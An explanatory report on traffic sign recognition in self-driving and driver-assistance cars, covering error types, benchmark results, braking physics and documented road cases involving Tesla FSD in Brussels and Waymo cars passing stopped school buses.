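# Misread traffic signs in self-driving vehicles: safety consequences, and how limits on recognition delay and error are set

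## How a car reads a traffic sign and acts on it

Traffic sign recognition finds road signs in a vehicle's camera images and identifies each one. Carmakers build it into driver-assistance systems, where a speed limit may only appear on the dashboard, and into self-driving systems, where a recognized sign can make the car slow down, stop or avoid a turn. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) describes the same range, from displaying signs at low levels of automation to responding to them at high levels. Machine-learned models read the signs, and they sometimes miss one, report one that is not there, or mistake a speed limit of 30 for 80. The consequences of such an error depend on the software between the camera and the brakes.

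### From image to brake

A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a sign that lowers the limit to 30 km/h. In the older design, which engineers call modular, separate programs process the sign in sequence, each passing a defined result to the next.

The car's software works from frames, which are single camera images, and usually processes many of them per second. A sign takes up very little of each frame. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (Maruf, Sadaf and colleagues, 2026) reports that signs typically fill about 0.2% of a road scene. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), based on work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, reports that a sign 200 m away may cover only 10 by 10 pixels. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so that sign would be about 20 pixels wide at 100 m and 40 at 50 m. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m per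 second, the car takes about 14 seconds to cover the whole 200 m and less than four to cover the last 50.

A detector searches the full camera frame and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign, giving each box a confidence score. A classifier then labels the contents of each box, for example as "speed limit 30". Many current detectors do both jobs in one pass. Together, the two steps make up recognition. At this stage the system processes each frame separately, so the label may flicker between 30 and 80 as the car gets closer.

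The tracker links the boxes and labels from successive frames that belong to the same physical sign, which also removes some single-frame errors. Standard trackers assume that objects cross the image at constant speed, but as the car approaches a sign, the sign grows and moves outwards in the image at an increasing rate. Lazar and colleagues therefore run two motion models side by side, one assuming constant acceleration and the other a constant rate of change of acceleration.

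Many systems then apply a confirmation rule before accepting a reading. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads speed limits at roadworks. It outputs a single speed value only after it has followed a sign for at least 15 frames and read the same number in at least 80% of them. The system runs at about 15 frames per second, so this takes at least a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 m.

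A car can read a sign correctly and still be wrong to obey it, because the sign may belong to a side road, face the other way, or form part of a larger information board. Lazar and colleagues add a filter that labels each tracked sign as readable, unreadable or seen from behind, and estimates how much of it is hidden and whether it applies to the car's own path. The filter treats signs more than 100 m away as not yet relevant. A car at 30 m/s covers that distance in 3.3 seconds.

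Next, the software combines the sign reading with map data. The *Speed Assist* section of an older Tesla Model S manual describes a camera that detects speed limit signs and software that compares them with GPS data. On roads without signs, the software uses the stored limit alone. According to Tesla's *Speed Assist* instructions for the Model 3, the screen may show no limit if the system is uncertain of the one it has. Robotaxi operator Waymo treats its detailed maps as a "prior", an expectation formed before the cameras add any information. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives a temporary stop sign as an example of what the car must handle live. Maps help least at roadworks, where speed limits change quickly and seldom reach the database.

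The planner receives the speed limit, the place where it begins, the road layout and the positions and movements of surrounding traffic, and produces a path with a speed for each point. Some planners do not use signs. The controller turns the planned speeds into throttle and brake commands. At a gentle deceleration of 1.5 m/s², slowing from 50 to 30 km/h takes 3.7 seconds and 41 m.

A driver-assistance system can read the sign but leave the planning to the driver. Polestar's *Road signs and speeding response* describes a car that displays the speed limit, warns a driver who exceeds it and, if the driver has switched the function on, makes the accelerator pedal less responsive.

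### Designs with no explicit sign reading

Because the software in the modular chain holds a value such as "30" between the classifier and the planner, an engineer can log that value, compare it with the real sign and write a requirement for how often the two may differ.

Much of the field has moved to *end-to-end* models. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on language-using driving models, defines these as models that map sensor inputs directly to driving actions, and contrasts them with chains of perception, prediction and planning. Tesla is the best-known case. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI software, similarly contrasts Tesla's single network with rivals' separate modules.

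In a pure version of this design, the network takes in images and outputs a driving path. The sign may well influence the path, but through a very large number of internal values, none of which has to represent "speed limit 30". Without such a value, engineers have no sign reading to check against a requirement such as "misread no more than one limit in ten thousand". They can still require the car to slow down after passing the sign, and test whether it does. If the car fails, though, the test alone will not show whether the network missed the sign, misread it as an 80, or read it correctly and followed the faster traffic anyway, and each of these faults needs a different repair.

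Waymo's main model passes learned internal representations between its components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the model also produces explicit objects, attributes and road-map elements so that other software can check its output while the car is driving. A separate layer tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, and its system differs less from Tesla's than either company's supporters suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points to EMMA, a Waymo research model that uses raw camera data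 to produce both a planned path and a list of perceived objects.

Engineers can measure the accuracy of such a list, but a network can produce a correct list and still plan a path without using it. A requirement on sign reading therefore constrains the car only if the path depends on the reading.

### Counting the errors

Where an explicit reading does exist, three kinds of error cover most of what can go wrong with it. A *miss* is a sign that is present but that the system does not report. A *phantom sign* is a report of a sign where there is none. A *wrong class* is a sign that the system finds but reads as a different one. The roadworks reader of Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues supplies a small real example. They tested it on about 35 minutes of driving past 39 fixed signs, all of them 25 or 55 mph limits, and the rates they report imply these counts:

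| Outcome | Count |
|---|---|
| Sign present, read correctly | 21 |
| Sign present, not reported (miss) | 18 |
| Sign present, read as another sign (wrong class) | 0 |
| No sign present, sign reported (phantom sign) | 1 |

*Recall* is the share of real signs that the system reads correctly, here 21 of 39 (53.85%). *Precision* is the share of its reports that are correct, here 21 of 22 (95.45%). Assigning a sign to the wrong class lowers both. If the system had read two of those 21 signs as the other limit, recall would have dropped to 19 of 39 (49%) and precision to 19 of 22 (86%).

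The system missed more signs than it falsely detected, partly because the team prioritised reliable readings. Its strict confirmation rule discarded signs whose labels were unstable, mostly in night-time rain or heavy fog. These misses mattered less than the recall figure suggests, because roadworks repeat their signs, and in nine of the ten clips the system had read a limit by the first or second sign. The percentages are rough because they are based on only 39 signs and one false detection.

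The meaning of a 54% recall depends on whether it is counted per frame or per sign after confirmation. A system that misses a sign in nearly half of all frames may still read it correctly well before the car arrives.

### Who has to catch the error

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. At Level 0 the human drives, sometimes with warnings from the car. At Level 1 the system assists with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the human must supervise throughout. Level 3 is the first level at which the human may look away. The system drives under limited conditions, and the human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system also drives under limited conditions but doesn't need a human to take over, and a Level 5 system would drive without those limits.

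Up to Level 2, then, a person should notice that the car has misread the 30. In Tesla's *About Self-Driving* the company makes it the driver's responsibility to watch the road and be ready to act at any time, and this covers Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* despite the name. Some of the reading stays with the driver too. When the map holds a limit that applies only at certain hours or in certain weather, Tesla displays it as a second number and leaves the driver to judge whether it is in force. A Level 4 robotaxi like Waymo's has nobody at the wheel to do that. (Who pays after a crash is a separate legal question.)

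The conditions in these definitions are called the *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. An error rate means little unless the domain is stated. Lazar and colleagues found that their pipeline failed to detect 0.32% of signs in towns and 1.16% on motorways. They attributed the difference largely to speed, since a faster car's camera captures each sign in fewer frames. A developer can meet a stricter limit by narrowing the domain, such as by excluding digital and temporary speed signs, which Tesla lists among the things that can make Speed Assist fail.

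### How accurate recognition is now

For years researchers measured progress on a German benchmark from the early 2010s, with about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. The largest test today is TS-1M, which Zhao, Qi and colleagues assembled from public datasets and other internet sources around the world for *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026). It has 1.27 million images in 454 classes, and roughly 293,000 of the images are artificially altered copies. Each image shows only a sign that someone has already found and cropped from its scene. The team trained 19 models on about a million of these images and tested them on the remaining 234,000.

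The best model in the main comparison was CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. It named 95.3% of the test signs correctly, or all but about one in 21. ResNet50, a standard image network, reached 92.6%. Three harder tests brought the scores down:

| Test | CLIP | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| Datasets, and usually whole regions, held out of training | 93.5% | 89.0% |
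| Crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels | 93.1% | 87.7% |
| Rare classes (fewer than 40 test images) | 92.9% | 83.8% |

LLaVA, a larger vision-language model, reached 97.0% in a separate experiment, in which the team trained it with written descriptions of typical scenes and traffic rules. But it was much slower than CLIP, processing 8 images per second on a powerful desktop graphics card compared with CLIP's 294. None of the 19 models is newer than 2023, so current ones may well do better.

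Scores fall again when the software also has to find the sign. Maruf and colleagues tested their detector on whole road scenes from Bangladesh, China and Germany and reported mean average precision of 74.7%, 79.4% and 84.0%, respectively. This measure combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true one closely enough, so the scores are not directly comparable with the accuracies on TS-1M. The Chinese and German scores also overstate how well the detector distinguishes signs, because those datasets sort signs into only three and four broad groups, such as "prohibitory", and a detector can score full marks without telling a 30 speed limit from an 80.

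Lazar and colleagues report a much better figure. Their pipeline failed to detect 0.49% of signs over more than 2,500 hours of driving in some 60 countries. But their detector's recall was 0.73, or 0.74 with the tracker added, on a smaller set of scenes that they chose for dense traffic, hidden signs and fast changes of viewpoint. The choice of scenes probably explains most of the gap. The 0.49% also counts only undetected signs, so it would not include a speed limit sign of 30 that the system detected but read as 80.

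### Why a score on clear crops says little about the road

A test on cropped images cannot measure two of the three kinds of error. It cannot count the signs that the detector missed, because every image contains a sign that somebody has already found, and it cannot count phantom signs, because no image shows an empty road. Zhao and colleagues list detection, behaviour over time and whole-system evaluation as future work.

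Distant signs are also harder to read because they appear smaller in the image. A sign that is 10 pixels wide at 200 m reaches 30 pixels at about 67 m. For the first two thirds of the approach, the car therefore has only images like those in TS-1M's low-clarity test, where ResNet50 gets one in eight wrong. The larger, clearer views come in the last 4.8 seconds at 50 km/h, and in the last 2.2 seconds at motorway speed (30 m/s). Small signs are also harder to detect. On Lazar and colleagues' data, average precision was 0.90 for signs more than 96 pixels across and 0.51 for those under 32. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) found that models of the Qwen family read signs in synthetic scenes about equally well at every distance up to 30 m. That result doesn't cover longer distances, and a car at 50 km/h travels 30 m in just over two seconds.

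After a car reads a sign correctly, it must still determine whether the sign applies to it. Lazar and colleagues' best method for this had a precision of 0.64, so more than a third of the signs it marked as relevant did not apply.

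## What counts as a misread sign, with cases from public roads

Besides missing a sign, reporting a phantom one or assigning the wrong class, a car can read a sign too late or keep changing its reading from frame to frame. It can also read a sign correctly but apply it to the wrong lane, vehicle, time or stretch of road.

### Six kinds of failure

Each kind of failure occurs in a different part of the software and needs its own requirement. The examples in this table all involve a 30 km/h sign.

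| Failure | Example | Stage at fault | Requirement that would forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | The car passes the sign and the software reports nothing | Detector, or a confirmation rule that rejects the sign | Report at least a stated share of readable signs |
| Phantom sign | The software reports a 30 where there is no sign | Detector | Make no more than a stated number of false reports per 1,000 km |
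| Wrong class | The software reads the 30 as an 80 | Classifier | Read no more than a stated share of 30 signs as a higher limit |
| Late reading | The software confirms the 30 as the car passes it | Any step from camera to confirmation rule | Confirm the reading at a stated distance before the sign |
| Unstable reading | The reported limit switches from 30 to 80 and back | Tracker and confirmation rule | Hold a confirmed limit until a new sign or rule replaces it |
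| Misapplied reading | The software reads the 30 correctly but drops it one street too early | Interpretation | Hold the legal limit for this vehicle, lane and hour on a stated share of the road |

Interpretation means deciding which signs apply to the car at that moment and working out the current speed limit from those signs, the map and the traffic rules. When the system recognizes a sign correctly but misapplies it, the error is in interpretation rather than recognition, and a better camera or classifier would not prevent it.

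The requirements also need different measures. Engineers can express misses as a share of the signs that a car passes. Phantom signs correspond to no real sign, so engineers have to count them per distance driven or per unit of driving time. Wrong classes need a separate figure for each confusion that matters, because reading a 30 as an 80 has very different consequences from reading it as a 20. A misapplied limit can last for kilometres, so the length of road on which the car held the wrong limit is more informative than the number of signs.

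Some category boundaries depend on choices that the requirement has to state. If a parked lorry completely hid the 30 sign, no software could have read it, and it would be unfair to count the miss against the recognition model. The car will still be going too fast, though, so the developer has to handle hidden signs another way, such as with map data.

Calling a reading late requires a deadline. A car braking gently, at 1.5 m/s², takes 41 m to slow from 50 to 30 km/h, so the software must confirm a 30 km/h sign at least 41 m before the car reaches it. If it confirms the reading only 20 m before the sign, the car passes the sign at √(13.9² − 2 × 1.5 × 20) = 11.5 m/s, or about 42 km/h, and doesn't slow to 30 km/h until 21 m further on. A test that checks only whether the software read the sign would count this as a success.

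An unstable reading can count as a different type of error at different stages of the software. If the label flickers between 30 and 80, the classifier is misclassifying the sign in some frames. A lenient confirmation rule passes the flickering label to the planner, while a strict one, like that of the roadworks reader, withholds it, so the system misses the sign. Engineers therefore have to report the stage at which they counted errors.

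Lorries in Europe often carry a round sticker showing their own top speed. If a car's software reads the "80" on one of these as a speed limit, the error is a phantom sign, because the digits are right but there is no traffic sign.

A car can also break a limit that its software has read and applied correctly. That is a planning failure, or sometimes a design choice, and it falls outside all six categories. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle defects, makes a similar distinction in a letter to Tesla about Full Self-Driving (FSD). Its investigation covers the system's ability to "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings, and whether the car's displays and warnings are accurate and early enough for a driver to step in.

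### A 30 sign and a 50 limit in Brussels

In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian association that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested Tesla's FSD on roads with low speed limits. The test covered about 400 km over three days, according to the Reuters story *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026).

*Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) is johanna.be's summary of its own tests in the Brussels region. FSD exceeded the legal limit on 55% of the 30 km/h segments tested and kept to it on the other 45%. On the segments where it exceeded the limit, it averaged 44 km/h, and more where traffic flowed freely.

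The limit shown on the car's screen is a better clue to the cause than the car's speed. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the screen showed the driver a wrong limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones. In many of these zones, the screen first showed that the car had recognised the 30 sign, then gave the limit as 50.

On those streets the software found the sign and read it correctly, which rules out a miss or a wrong class. It then displayed a different limit, so the error was in interpretation, a misapplied reading. On streets where the screen never showed the sign, the software may have missed it.

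The testers could not inspect the software, but the number 50 may be a clue because it is the usual limit in built-up areas elsewhere in Belgium. Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* explains that 30 km/h is the general rule in the capital, with limits of 50 or 70 on certain major roads. The screen would show what the testers saw if the software treated a zone sign as covering only a short stretch and then fell back on the usual Belgian limit, or if out-of-date map data overrode the camera. The testers could determine the cause from a log of where the software got the limit at each moment, but only Tesla can provide one.

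FSD also had trouble where the speed limit depends on the type of street. In residential zones, where Belgian law sets a limit of 20 km/h, it exceeded the limit in 42% of the cases Johanna.be examined. On cycle streets the limit is 30 km/h and drivers may not overtake cyclists. Landymore reports that FSD did not show the correct limit on any of the six cycle streets in the test, and that the driver had to abort several attempts to overtake. The sign for a cycle street shows a picture rather than a speed, so the software needs the rules that go with it. FSD may have missed the sign, or read it without having those rules. The authorities had expected this difficulty. EVwire reports that an earlier 5,000 km test of FSD in Belgium was designed to cover bicycle streets, built-up areas and supplementary signs, among other local features.

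It is harder to tell whether the wrong limit caused the speeding. Software working to a limit of 50 could drive at 44 without exceeding it, but Tesla also allows FSD to exceed a limit it has identified correctly. In *Article 39*, its evidence for an exemption from European rules, Tesla asks for permission for FSD to drive faster than the detected limit in certain cases, to suit the surrounding traffic. Sweden's transport agency was "quite surprised" to learn of this, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026).

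Tesla's filing also describes a function called "vision max speed", which can raise the car's maximum speed above the limit the system has determined. Tesla presents this partly as a correction, because the system's limit is sometimes wrong. That may help when the limit is too low, but in Brussels the displayed limit was already too high, so raising the maximum could only make the error worse.

To support its request, Tesla took 708 samples of European driving in which the car was exceeding the system's limit, and left out those in slow traffic. In 98% of the remaining 680, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. Because the samples include only speeding cars, they can't be used to estimate how often FSD speeds. Each also had to include another vehicle ahead or behind, so the study doesn't cover empty streets. The car in Brussels may have been following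 a wrong limit, the traffic, or both.

Tesla did not respond to Reuters about the Belgian test. In a study released earlier in September, it had said that its cars do not speed excessively with FSD on and match the traffic around them. On 7 September, Johanna.be had sent its report to the Flemish transport ministry and to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, both of which had approved FSD. RDW replied that it would consider the report as part of its monitoring, and that any conclusion needed "a thorough evaluation of all relevant information and context". Xavier Lesenne, the Flemish ministry's spokesperson, called FSD "a learning system" and said that the driver "remains 100% responsible".

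Neither authority disputed the measurements in the replies Reuters reported. The ministry's answer depends on the driver noticing the error, but the screen showed a limit of 50, and a driver who had overlooked the zone sign would have had little reason to doubt it.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from its left side while children get on or off. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, counts these as traffic control devices, along with ordinary road signs. No map can store their position, because they move with the bus and apply only while it is loading or unloading.

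On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm.

Waymo first said that the bus partly blocked a driveway and made it hard for the car to see the lights and the stop sign, according to the news aggregator All Global News. That would be a recognition problem, though better software might not solve it if the sign was hidden. The explanation is plausible because the car came from the right and the stop arm was on the left, but that doesn't explain why the car kept going once it had rounded the bus.

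Waymo gave a different cause when it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. The account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is the company's own, as is normal for a recall report. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software in a car waiting for a school bus could determine that the car was in the way and move it before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo then updated the software so that the rule against holding up other vehicles no longer overrode the need to stay stopped.

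If this account is right, the cars recognised the stopped bus well enough to slow down or stop for it. The fault was then in prediction and planning, and more accurate sign reading would not have fixed it. It is less clear whether the same fault explains the Atlanta incident. The first event that Waymo traced to this fault also happened on 22 September, but the recall report doesn't name the city, and it describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, not one that stopped.

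Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and reported no collisions. It finished updating its cars on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to.

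Local counts suggest that this fault was not the whole problem. Waymo received 20 citations in Austin between the start of the school year and 1 December, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By late January 2026 the district had documented 23 incidents, some after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The August release cannot have caused any of those nine that happened before it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents separately from NHTSA, opened an inquiry on 23 January.

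On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

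The update may still have had an effect. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year later. If the agency's count runs up to that date, most of the incidents would have come after the update even if it had halved the number per month, though that would still have left a serious problem.

NHTSA has not yet identified the cause of the later incidents. The cars may have failed to see a stop arm, wrongly judged that it didn't apply to their lane, or recognised it and planned badly. A person may also have played a part. In its letter, the agency asks Waymo how its remote assistants decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus. It also requests video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of what others would do. Where the video doesn't explain the car's behaviour, it asks for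 further views of perception and planning. With those records, investigators could distinguish a recognition failure from a planning failure.

### Tesla robotaxis in school zones

In October 2026 NHTSA began to evaluate a petitioner's claim that Tesla's driverless taxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, drive too fast in active school zones, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). The petition includes video of several incidents, and the evaluation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. When the story appeared, the agency had not decided whether to open a full investigation, and Tesla had not responded to Bloomberg.

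The evidence so far doesn't identify a cause. A school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing, so the software has to read the sign and determine whether the limit is in force. A speeding car might have missed the sign or confirmed it too late. It might have read the sign correctly but applied the ordinary limit when the school-zone limit was in force. Or it might have had the right limit and exceeded it to keep up with traffic, as Tesla's European filing allows.

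In Tesla's ordinary cars, the driver has to judge whether such a limit is in force. A Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so the software has to determine this, and a passenger who notices a mistake cannot brake.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure can happen, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of opportunities to fail, which reports from public roads seldom include.

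The Waymo recall shows how misleading a substitute can be. According to NHTSA's account of the Atlanta incident, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025. The recall report lists 12 citations within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles involved no stopped school bus, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Austin's count depends on cameras mounted on the buses.

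The better denominator is the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number, but the text of its November query doesn't give it and refers only to "a large number" of incidents. Sources also differ on the local totals. St-Pierre's article of November 2026 gives 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta, both lower than the figures Education Week had published in January.

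Johanna.be did count the opportunities for error, but its percentages may not apply elsewhere. If the software falls back on 50 soon after each zone sign, it will show the wrong limit on nearly every street in a 30 zone, and the right one in a city where 50 is the rule. The 90% figure would then depend mainly on where the group chose to drive. Another month on the same streets would make the figure more precise, but it still might not apply elsewhere. Some samples are also very small. A system that displayed the correct limit on 39% of cycle streets would still get six out of six wrong about one time in 20.

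Tesla's filing contains much larger samples. Between June and November 2025 its trained drivers repeatedly drove fixed routes in six European cities. They had to take over from FSD at the following rates:

| Feature on the route | Tests | Driver took over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 7.1% |
| Digital speed sign | 3,539 | 68 | 1.9% |
| Living street | 199 | 3 | 1.5% |
| School zone | 652 | 3 | 0.5% |

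Tesla says it did not intend these routes to be statistically representative. The stop-sign tests come from 611 runs, with between four and five tests per run, so the cars met the same few signs repeatedly. Tesla reports no safety-critical event in any of the tests. The cause of a takeover is also unclear. At a stop sign, the software may have missed the sign, or read it and failed to stop the car completely.

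The failure rate on living streets depends heavily on how failure is defined. Tesla uses the term for low-speed streets where pedestrians have priority, much like Belgium's residential zones. Its drivers took over in 1.5% of tests, while Johanna.be found FSD speeding in 42% of the cases it examined. The streets were in different cities, which may account for part of the gap. But Johanna.be compared the car's speed with the legal limit, while Tesla's score depended on whether the driver stepped in. A car driving at 30 km/h in a 20 zone would fail Johanna.be's test but could pass Tesla's if the driver let it continue.

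## How a wrong reading becomes a wrong speed, stop or turn

A misread sign can change the car's movement in three main ways. A speed limit sign changes the speed that the controller aims for. A stop or yield sign adds a point where the car may have to stop. A no-entry, one-way or no-turn sign removes a road or a turn from the available routes. The effect of an error depends on which of these the sign controls:

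| Error | Speed limit sign | Stop or yield sign | No-entry, one-way or no-turn sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | The car keeps its old target speed | The car drives on without stopping or giving way | The forbidden road or turn stays available |
| Phantom sign | The car speeds up or slows down without reason | The car brakes where other drivers don't expect it | The car avoids a legal road, or finds no route at all |
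| Wrong class | The car aims for the wrong speed | The car treats a stop sign as a yield sign and may not halt | The car avoids a legal turn and may make the forbidden one |

The table assumes that the error reaches the planner, although trackers, confirmation rules and maps stop many errors before that point.

### A speed sign sets the target speed

Cruise control holds a set speed, which the driver normally chooses, but some cars can replace it with a limit read from a road sign. In Ford's example, the system detects a 50 mph sign and sets the cruise speed to 50 mph, or somewhat above or below if the driver has chosen a margin. The controller receives only a number, so it follows the limit even when the limit is wrong.

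A similar function from Mercedes-Benz adjusts the car's speed by the time it reaches the sign. It does not automatically adopt limits below 20 km/h. This prevents a false reading of 5 or 10 km/h from slowing the car almost to a halt, but the driver has to slow down for real limits that low.

When a car misses a speed limit sign, it keeps its previous target speed. If a car on a 50 km/h road misses a 30 sign, it will continue at 50 until another sign or the map corrects it. If it misses the sign that ends a 30 zone, it will drive too slowly, which is usually less dangerous. A false limit can raise or lower the target speed. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists several likely sources, including signs on other vehicles, signs placed between the main road and an exit, and signs near the road. Some of these errors would come from misapplying a real sign rather than detecting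 one that isn't there, but the controller receives the wrong limit either way.

The software must also determine where a limit begins and ends. Lanelet2, an open-source map format for self-driving cars, ties each rule to particular lanes and can store the lines where it starts and ends. According to *Tagging Regulatory Elements*, published by the German research centre FZI, Lanelet2 by default ignores rules that apply only under certain conditions, such as a speed limit for wet roads. A car using that default could read such a sign correctly and still keep its old target speed.

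### Reading a 30 as an 80

A car is driving at 30 km/h, the speed limit on that street. Its software reads a 30 sign as an 80, and the controller accelerates at 1.5 m/s². Four seconds later, the car has covered 45 m and is travelling at about 52 km/h. A pedestrian then steps into the road 20 m ahead. The car keeps its speed for a 1-second reaction time, then brakes at 7 m/s².

Before the error, the car would have stopped in about 13 m. It now needs 29 m, made up of 14.3 m during the reaction time and 14.7 m of braking. It reaches the pedestrian after only 5.7 m of braking, still moving at about 40 km/h, which is faster than it was driving before it misread the sign.

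These assumptions are reasonable for a dry road. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) also uses a 1-second reaction time for a human driver, and a friction coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt, which allows braking at up to about 7.4 m/s². The example is lenient in assuming that the car stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian appears. If the car kept accelerating during the reaction time, it would hit the pedestrian at about 49 km/h.

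The outcome depends heavily on how long the wrong limit lasts:

| Time spent accelerating | Speed reached | Stopping distance | Speed at the pedestrian, 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 km/h | 13 m | Stops in time |
| 1 s | 35 km/h | 17 m | Stops in time |
| 2 s | 41 km/h | 21 m | 10 km/h |
| 3 s | 46 km/h | 25 m | 29 km/h |
| 4 s | 52 km/h | 29 m | 40 km/h |

The car could still stop before reaching the pedestrian if the software corrected the limit within about 1.9 seconds and the car then stopped accelerating. A label that changes to 80 for only a few frames would therefore do little harm here, even if the controller acted on it at once.

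At least one similar error has been reported on the road. In *Tesla Cybertruck Owner Reports That His Truck Incorrectly Read the 25 MPH*, Aregay (2026) describes a truck that began to accelerate quickly in a residential area after, according to its owner, it read a 25 mph limit as 55. The owner's account is not enough to rule out other causes, such as a wrong limit in the map.

### Braking for a limit that is too low

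Reading a speed limit as lower than it is makes the car brake. If a car travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway reads the 130 limit as 30, its target speed drops by 100 km/h. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) lists abrupt braking as well as acceleration among the effects of misclassifying a sign. It gives the highest of its three severity ratings both to reading a 120 limit as 60 and to reading a 60 limit as 120.

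When a car brakes for a misread sign, the danger comes mainly from the traffic behind. If the following driver brakes exactly as hard as the car in front, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the driver's reaction time. Slowing from 130 to 30 km/h means losing 27.8 m/s, so with a one-second reaction time the gap shrinks by 28 m. A driver following one second behind at 130 km/h has a gap of 36 m and just avoids a collision. If that driver took 1.5 seconds to react, the cars would collide, because avoiding a collision would require a gap of at least 42 m.

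Carmakers can reduce this risk by limiting how hard the system brakes. Mercedes-Benz's distance-keeping cruise control uses at most half of the maximum possible deceleration. At half of 7 m/s², slowing from 130 to 30 km/h would take about eight seconds, which gives an attentive driver time to press the accelerator and the driver behind time to brake harder. But the same limit could prevent the car from slowing in time for a real sign that it has read late.

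Some drivers have blamed unexpected braking on sign-recognition errors. Washington, in *My Volkswagen Suddenly Slams On The Brakes At 80 MPH*, quotes a driver whose car braked hard at 130 km/h, apparently in response to a 30 sign on a parallel road. Another driver reported that a Volkswagen ID.3 tried to slow to 5 mph when it detected a 5-tonne weight limit sign on a bridge. If the drivers' explanations are right, the first car applied a sign meant for another road, and the second mistook a weight limit for a speed limit. Both accounts come from online comments.

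### A stop or yield sign adds a stopping point

To make a car stop, the planner has to turn the sign into a position on the road. Autoware's *Stop Line* explains how one module of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, does this:

1. It finds where the car's planned path crosses a stop line.
2. It moves back along the path by a safety margin and the distance from the car's reference point to its front bumper, and places the stopping point there.
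3. It sets the planned speed to zero for the path beyond that point, so that the controller brakes to a halt.
4. Once the car has been stationary for the required time, it removes the stopping point, and the car can continue.

This module takes the stop line from the map, not the camera, so a recognition error can't remove a line that the map contains. But the module alone would not stop the car for a temporary sign missing from the map.

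Other designs rely more on the camera. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, from a Model S manual, describes a driver-assistance function that marks the car's planned stopping point with a red line on the screen. If no line appears, the car does not slow down or stop for the junction. According to the manual, the car may not respond to a junction if a tree or large vehicle blocks the camera's view, and a false detection can make it slow down unexpectedly. The driver has to step in after either error, but a miss is harder to notice because the only clue is the missing line.

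A car that misreads a speed limit may still slow down by some of the required amount. If it misses a stop sign, sign recognition won't trigger any braking, and the car could enter the junction at full speed unless it responds to something else, such as a crossing vehicle.

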